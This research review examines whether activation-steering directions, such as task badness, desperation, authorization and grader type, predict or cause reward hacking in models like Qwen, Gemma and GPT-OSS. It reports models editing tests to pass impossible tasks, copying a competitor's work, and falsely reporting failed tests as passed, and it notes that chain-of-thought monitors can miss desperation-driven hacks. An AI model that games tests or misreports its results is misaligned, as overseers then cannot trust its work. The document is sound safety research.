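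Researchers could also score existing rollouts along a topic direction and a commitment direction, then fit a model that predicts hacking from both scores. If the commitment score still predicts hacking among rollouts with similar topic scores, the commitment direction captures something beyond the topic. Both scores would have to come from activations before the hack.

Meek and colleagues could test this causally with the directions they built. They could add the part shared by hacking and declining, which seems to contain both the topic and the approach to a decision, and count hacks and honest submissions separately. If the topic promotes cheating, hacks should make up a larger share of the outcomes. If the shared part only makes the decision come sooner, both hacks and honest submissions should happen earlier, but in the same proportions as before.

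## Does steering along a direction change how often a model cheats?

Steering can show that a direction influences cheating, as long as random directions of the same size don't have the same effect. But it can't show that the unsteered model cheats because of that direction. Steering might lower the hack rate by weakening the plan to hack, by making the model worse at carrying out any plan, or by changing what it believes about its task.

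The average effect can also hide a lot of variation between samples. When Braun and colleagues steered a chat model toward 36 behaviours, about a third of the samples moved the wrong way. For individual behaviours, the share ranged from 3% to 50%. Steering that lowers the overall hack rate may therefore make some runs more likely to end in a hack.

### A task that is going badly

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues ran the most detailed steering experiments on reward hacking, using a "task badness" direction they built from stories about tasks going well or badly. They first measured the direction in unsteered runs of Qwen3.6-27B on ImpossibleBench, comparing 48 runs that cheated with 48 that didn't. Over the ten turns before the first edit to a test file, the score in cheating runs rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the length of the activation. In the other runs it rose by only 0.2 percentage points.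 The two groups separated about five turns before the hack, and the size of the rise distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.77. After the model tampered with the tests, the score fell to 0.8% by the end of the run, while in runs that kept failing honestly it ended at 5.6%.

The researchers then steered the model at one layer while it attempted two corrupted tasks, one that it nearly always hacked and one that it hacked less than half the time. The dose is a fraction of the activation's length, and negative doses subtract task badness:

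| Dose | Hack rate, first task | Hack rate, second task |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0% | – |
| −0.375 | 10% | – |
| −0.25 | 39% | – |
| −0.125 | 83% | – |
| 0 | 97% | 41% |
| +0.125 | – | 75% |
| +0.25 | – | 87% |

With steering at −0.25, the model still recognised that no honest program could pass the tests, but it kept trying honest fixes for longer. In the runs that still ended in a hack, it first edited the tests at a median of turn 62, compared with turn 45 without steering. The other runs continued until they reached the submission limit. Part of the fall in hacking from 97% to 39% may therefore be a delay, and more of these runs might have ended in a hack with a higher limit.

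Other directions had weaker effects on the first task at the same steering strength. Subtracting a direction for desperation left the hack rate at 64%. The rate was 77% with a direction for hard tasks that are progressing, 80% with one for impossible tasks, and 83% with one for nostalgia. A random direction had no effect.

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also split task badness into a mood part, which lies in the space spanned by their 53 emotion directions, and a remainder, then scaled both to full length. Subtracting the mood part lowered the hack rate to 33%, while subtracting the remainder lowered it only to 70%, so much of the effect seems to come from something like distress.

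Comparing the task badness direction with a single random direction gives only weak evidence that the effect is specific to task badness. If task badness were no better than a random direction, it would still have the larger effect half the time. It would have to outperform 19 random directions for the probability of ranking first by chance to fall to 1 in 20. The comparisons with desperation and impossibility are more informative, because those directions also represent concepts in the model but had smaller effects.

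The doses are also much larger than anything that happens naturally. The natural rise before a hack was about 2.3% of the activation's length, roughly a tenth of the dose that cut hacking to 39%. If the effect on the log-odds of hacking is proportional to the dose, a push the size of the natural rise would raise the hack rate on the second task from 41% to about 48%. Removing the natural rise on the first task would lower the rate from 97% to about 96%. These rough estimates may understate the effect, because the natural state probably involves many layers and the researchers steered only one. But they suggest that task badness accounts for only part of the hacking, as Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also conclude.

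A more direct test would cap the score at its level early in the run, which would remove only the natural rise. If the model still hacked as often, the rise would not be an important cause of the hacking.

### When the model stops noticing that it has failed

At a dose of −0.5, Qwen stopped cheating entirely, but this was because it took failed tests for passed ones and so had no reason to cheat. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that a test had passed immediately after receiving output showing that it had failed. Among runs without a hack, Qwen pointed out the contradiction in the tests in 99% of its replies to a rejection at −0.25, 54% at −0.375 and 10% at −0.5.

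Ordinary capability tests would mostly miss this. At a dose of −0.25, scores on four general benchmarks stayed within two points of the unsteered model's. At −0.5, accuracy fell by 5.8 points on school mathematics problems and 3.7 points on a broad knowledge test, but did not clearly change on the other two. At −0.5, the model also solved the uncorrupted version of the coding task in 20 of 20 runs. That result would not expose the problem, because a model that always thinks it has passed will usually be right when the task is solvable.

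If researchers measured only the hack rate, −0.5 would look like the best setting. To notice the problem, they also need a task that the model fails and has to report failing correctly.

### The same direction in two other models

In GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was high in all failing runs, whether or not they ended in a hack. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues steered the model along the task badness direction on a programming problem with the planted zzz function. Subtracting the direction (a dose of −0.10) lowered the hack rate from 18.7% to 4.0%, but adding it (+0.05) didn't raise the rate.

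The random directions make even the reduction hard to interpret. One of them left the hack rate at 18.7%. The other lowered it to 0.7%, further than task badness did, but also tripled the output length and raised the share of honest solutions to 60%, apparently because the model reasoned for much longer before acting. The pooled hack rate for the two random directions was 9.8%, significantly above the 4.0% for task badness. But under their preregistered rule, the researchers could not call the effect specific to task badness. They would have called it specific if they had tested only the first random direction.

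Steering also changed how often GPT-OSS finished its answers. On a benchmark of 541 instructions, the unsteered model hit its token limit while still reasoning on 84. Subtracting the task badness direction at −0.10 reduced this to 22, and adding it at +0.05 raised it to 147. So the direction influences how long the model reasons, which could affect how often it hacks even if its underlying tendency to cheat stays the same.

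The results for Gemma-4-31B on ImpossibleBench were closer to Qwen's. The hack rate was 42% without steering, 56% at a dose of +0.06, 31% at −0.06 and 20% at −0.12. Steering along a random direction had no significant effect, even though Gemma's activations naturally vary as much along that direction as along task badness. Scores on the general benchmarks stayed within three points.

Steering had no clear effect on CheatBench, where Gemma's work is always rejected and Gemma can open and copy a competitor's deliverable. Gemma cheated in 35 of 100 runs without steering, 32 with task badness subtracted and 43 with it added. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest this is because task badness drives only deliberate cheating, and the CheatBench instructions don't explicitly forbid using the competitor's file. But with 100 runs per group, the difference between two groups is uncertain by about 13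 points either way, so an effect as large as the 11-point drop on ImpossibleBench at the same dose could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Desperation that doesn't show in the text

The work on task badness follows an experiment that Anthropic's interpretability team published in April 2026. The team built directions for emotion concepts in a Claude model and found that steering toward desperation increased reward hacking. According to Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues, the team also found that desperation can drive a hack without leaving any emotional trace in the text. A monitor that searches the chain of thought for signs of desperation could therefore miss it.

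The state can also show in what the model writes. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues added the task badness direction to Qwen at a strength of +0.25, the model wrote more about frustration and failure, including that it had been "going in circles". They also built their own desperation direction. Adding it to Qwen raised hacking on the second task from 41% to 83%, about as much as task badness did. In Gemma, subtracting the desperation direction had no effect at −0.06 but lowered the hack rate to 28% at −0.12.

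Steering a model toward calm may not always reduce cheating. *Emotion steering moves cheat* describes an independent researcher's experiments on Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model. The prompt said that seven attempts at a coding benchmark had failed and that the model would be shut down if the eighth failed too. The model could cheat by setting a variable that falsely marked its solution as verified. It cheated in 26% of runs without steering, 44% when steered toward calm and confidence, and 4% when steered away from them. In a second scenario, where the model could copy answers from a file, steering in either direction reduced cheating from 46% to 8% or less.

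The post is weak evidence, partly because LessWrong's automatic filter rejected it under a rule against text written with language models. It also describes no test with random directions unrelated to emotion. In the second scenario, steering in both directions reduced cheating, as one would expect if steering just disrupted the model.

### A passing state and a standing tendency

Steering shows that changing a model's state during a run can change how likely it is to cheat. The model's standing tendency also depends on how often it enters that state and how it behaves once there. For a given task x, the hack rate is

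P(hack | x) = Σ P(s | x) P(hack | s, x)

where the sum runs over the possible states s. Task badness measures something about s. The first factor is how readily the model gets into each state on this task, and the second is how often it hacks when it does. Two checkpoints could have identical task-badness scores after ten failures but different hack rates, because training taught one of them to edit the tests and the other to report the problem. This fits the finding that 73% of the Qwen runs that never cheated still reached the level at which others hacked.

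Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for a related direction in Qwen3-8B that represents how likely the model's current approach is to succeed (its "value"). They generated 300 conversations in which a model tries to guess a hidden rule and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt, then compared activations just before and just after the model satisfied the rule. Steering toward high value made Qwen reconsider less often on mathematics problems and write fewer comments in its code. Steering toward low value had the opposite effects.

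The researchers then trained 50 versions of the model to prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit", over other words. The preferred word had the highest value score among four or five options in 21% of trials before training and 36% afterwards. The score still measures a passing state, but training permanently changed what raises it. Rewarding a model for hacks might likewise teach it to treat a hack as a sign that the task is going well. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues raise a similar concern because task badness falls after a hack. Neither group has tested this in reinforcement learning.

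When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues rebuilt the value axis in Qwen3.6-27B, its cosine similarity with task badness was 0.00, even though value and task badness sound like opposites. The rebuilt axis separated its own held-out examples with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with over 0.95 for the original. It did not separate stories of tasks going well from stories of tasks going badly. One direction may represent confidence in the next step and the other distress about the whole task, or they may differ because of how the researchers constructed them. Either way, a direction's name does not reliably indicate what else it will predict.

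*From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* interprets its probe's score as a "latent policy state", roughly a lasting property of each fine-tuned model. Steering against a reward-hacking direction reduced exploits in some models trained on a mixture of hacking and ordinary examples. This shows that the direction can affect cheating in those models, though a state can lead to an exploit only when the environment makes one possible.

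### A probe that predicts cheating but doesn't control it

The experiments on Gemma-2-2B also tested two directions taken from probes. The researcher trained a linear probe on the activations of responses to predict whether the model had cheated, then subtracted the probe's direction at every token while the model wrote new responses. The second direction came from a probe for how the model engaged with the task. Each direction was compared with unsteered responses in three test conditions, and two Claude models judged the responses. In five of the six comparisons, the rate of cheating changed by no more than ten points according to both judges. In the sixth, it fell by 30 points according to one judge but not the other.

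A direction for authorization worked much better. The researcher built it from 100 pairs of stories in which an AI agent does something with or without permission. Adding and subtracting it changed the rate of cheating in seven of nine conditions. The largest effect was on a task where the model could send a false success message to a server. Subtracting the direction reduced cheating from 65% to 20%, and adding it raised cheating to 72%. On a harmless control task, the model still completed its work every time.

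*Emotion steering moves cheat* explains the contrast by claiming that adding directions works and suppressing probe directions doesn't. But subtracting the authorization direction also reduced cheating. The two experiments used different directions, built from different examples, and applied them at different layers. They show that steering along this probe's direction was a poor way to control cheating, but not why.

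The negative result is also uncertain, because the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the probe direction. Each comparison had only 30 to 50 responses per group, so a single difference was uncertain by 20 to 25 percentage points. The judges also disagreed. In one condition, one judge found cheating in 80% of the unsteered responses and the other found it in 33% of the same responses. Random labelling errors make a real difference look smaller and so harder to detect.

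The post includes no random-direction control for the authorization result. A second version of the direction, built from 50 pairs, had almost no effect on cheating, although its cosine similarity with the first version, which worked, was 0.67. A third version worked well, although its similarity with the first was slightly lower, at 0.60.

If the authorization direction is accurately named, steering along it may change whether the model represents the trick as allowed. In that case, more cheating would not necessarily mean that the model is more prone to break rules. Researchers could check this by asking the steered model whether the trick is permitted and by testing it on tasks where the prompt clearly forbids the trick.

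### How a direction can predict without causing

One reason is that the most accurate probe usually doesn't point along the difference between the two groups. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains this with linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for separating two groups. Let Δμ be the difference between the average activations for hacks and for other examples, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations within each group. The probe's weights are

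w = Σ⁻¹ Δμ

If the numbers in an activation vary independently, the probe's weight on each number is the gap between its average for hacks and its average for other examples, divided by its variance. Suppose an activation contains only two numbers. The first has a gap of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and the second has a gap of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Both separate hacks from other examples equally well, but their weights are 2/4 = 0.5 and 0.1/0.01 = 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the second number.

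Suppose only the first number affects whether the model hacks. Moving two units against the probe's direction lowers that number by about 0.1. Moving two units against Δμ lowers it by almost 2, the whole gap between hacks and other examples. Steering against the probe's direction therefore does little to prevent hacks, even though the probe predicts them better than either number alone. Multiplying the probe's weights w by the covariance matrix Σ recovers the better steering direction, since Σw = Δμ.

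Experiments on other behaviours support this explanation. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricts probes to directions that have a large effect on the model's later computation. Median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, but steering with these probes worked much better, often about as well as steering with a difference in means. Directions that affected behaviour therefore contained most of the information needed to detect a concept, but the unrestricted probes had used other directions.

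A direction can also represent something real without affecting whether the model cheats. For example, a model's activations might represent that it has just written a hack. A probe could read this representation perfectly, but erasing it wouldn't prevent the hack, which would already be written. In the Gemma-2-2B experiments, the cheating probe's score peaked about 55% of the way through cheating responses, which would fit this explanation. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls representations "epiphenomenal" when researchers can read them from the activations but they don't affect the output.

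The direction that best detects a property can be very different from the one that controls the related behavior. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone (2026) found a direction that separated real entities from invented ones with an AUROC of 1.000, but it was at an angle of about 83° to the direction that made the model refuse to answer. Rotating the detection direction by only 15° toward the refusal direction produced refusals for 73% and 60% of the invented entities in two new categories, with 1.8% false positives. But for a choice between two output formats, a single direction both detected the format and changed it. The angle between two directions doesn't reliably predict whether the one that detects a behavior will also control it, so a steering experiment is still necessary.

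*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) compares two directions from probes that were equally accurate at the same layer. The directions were at right angles, and steering along them had opposite results. The researchers could not have used probe accuracy to choose between them.

Steering along a single direction can fail because the model stores the same information in several places. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) takes a direction from a probe for how errors spread through a model's reasoning. In 11,556 generations, steering along it did no better than steering along four random directions. Steering along eight directions at once changed the outcome in 14 of 57 examples of one type (25%), compared with at most 5% for any single direction. If steering along one direction doesn't change how often a model hacks, that is therefore weak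 evidence that the activations behind the hacking don't matter.

### A direction for cheating in a coding model

*Steering Away From Shortcuts*, a thesis from the University of California San Diego, builds a "cheating direction" from contrasting examples and subtracts it at several layers of a coding model. The evaluation covers 103 ImpossibleBench tasks. The table gives the results without steering, with steering only while the model reads the prompt, and with steering throughout:

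| Steering | Cheating | Legitimate solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 23.3% |
| Prompt only | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| Prompt and response | 1.0% | 13.5% |

Steering nearly halved the legitimate solutions, so part of the fall in cheating may come from a general loss of ability, which might make the model worse at cheating too. The thesis abstract doesn't report a comparison with steering along a random direction, which would show how much cheating falls when steering does this much damage. Meek and colleagues largely avoided this damage when they steered Qwen3.5-27B.

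The cheating rates also come from small counts, about eight, four and one of the 103 tasks. On the tasks where the model was most inclined to cheat, the order of the two steering methods reversed. Steering only the prompt eliminated cheating, while steering throughout left a rate of 6.3%. If that subset had 16 tasks, which would fit the published percentages, the difference is a single task.

The thesis concludes that the model commits to cheating mainly while it processes the prompt. But steering at that stage may change how the model interprets the task, which affects everything it writes later, rather than changing a commitment to cheat. The Gemma-2-2B experiments found little sign of an early commitment. Probes on the last token of the prompt predicted cheating with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90 within the conditions they were trained on, but only 0.49 to 0.52 on a new condition, because they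 had mostly learned which conditions led to more cheating.

### Automated and human graders

*Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* uses a direction built from prompts that don't mention cheating. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B 270 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contained the same task, but one said that a script would verify the answer and the other said that a human would evaluate it. The researchers took the difference in activations at the last token of the prompt and added it at every token while the model worked.

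Steering had mixed effects on hacking. On School of Reward Hacks, steering toward a human grader made the model more likely to give a better answer that would score lower under the stated rule. In a chess game against a much stronger program, the same steering made it less likely to cheat by tampering with the game. Steering toward an automated grader increased the model's reasoning about cheating at chess, but not how often it cheated.

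On ImpossibleBench, however, the model hacked more when steered toward a human grader. It usually explained the hack at length, saying the user had asked it to pass all the tests and there was no other way to pass them. The researchers guess that the model expected a person to read this explanation, which would make the hack less harmful, and was also more eager to please the user.

Steering toward an automated grader also made the model more willing to harm people in fictional scenarios. The researchers think this may reflect different personas that training has tied to different kinds of grading, but say they are unsure how to interpret the results. In capability tests, steering in either direction slightly lowered accuracy on mathematics problems but made no significant difference on 100 coding tasks. Even on these control tasks, the model cheated in 6 to 15 of 100 attempts by looking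 up the fix in the repository's later history.

The original experiments had no random-direction control, but a reader of the post ran one. The reader also noticed that the prompts changed both who graded the answer and whether the grader looked for exact correctness or overall quality. He or she separated these into two directions and steered with each. The "hacking gap" below appears to be the difference between an answer's score under the stated rule and its general quality, and the other measure is how often the model caused a man's death in a fictional scenario. Positive doses point toward automated grading or exact correctness:

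| Direction | Hacking gap at −0.3 | Hacking gap at +0.3 | Deaths at −0.3 | Deaths at +0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 32 | 14% | 84% |
| Type of grader only | 8 | 30 | 32% | 74% |
| Correctness or quality only | 11 | 16 | 22% | 92% |
| Random | 17 | 14 | 54% | 36% |

The hacking gap varies with the type of grader, and steering along the random direction barely changes it. The death rate is harder to interpret because steering along the random direction shifts it by 18 points here and shifted the leaking rate in another scenario by 46 points. These results come from one reader's quick replication, and a single random direction is a weak control, as it was for task badness in Qwen.

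The original direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.005 with a direction built from instructions to look for or avoid loopholes. Steering can therefore change how much a model exploits its scoring rule even when the direction is nearly orthogonal to the model's representation of an instruction to exploit loopholes.
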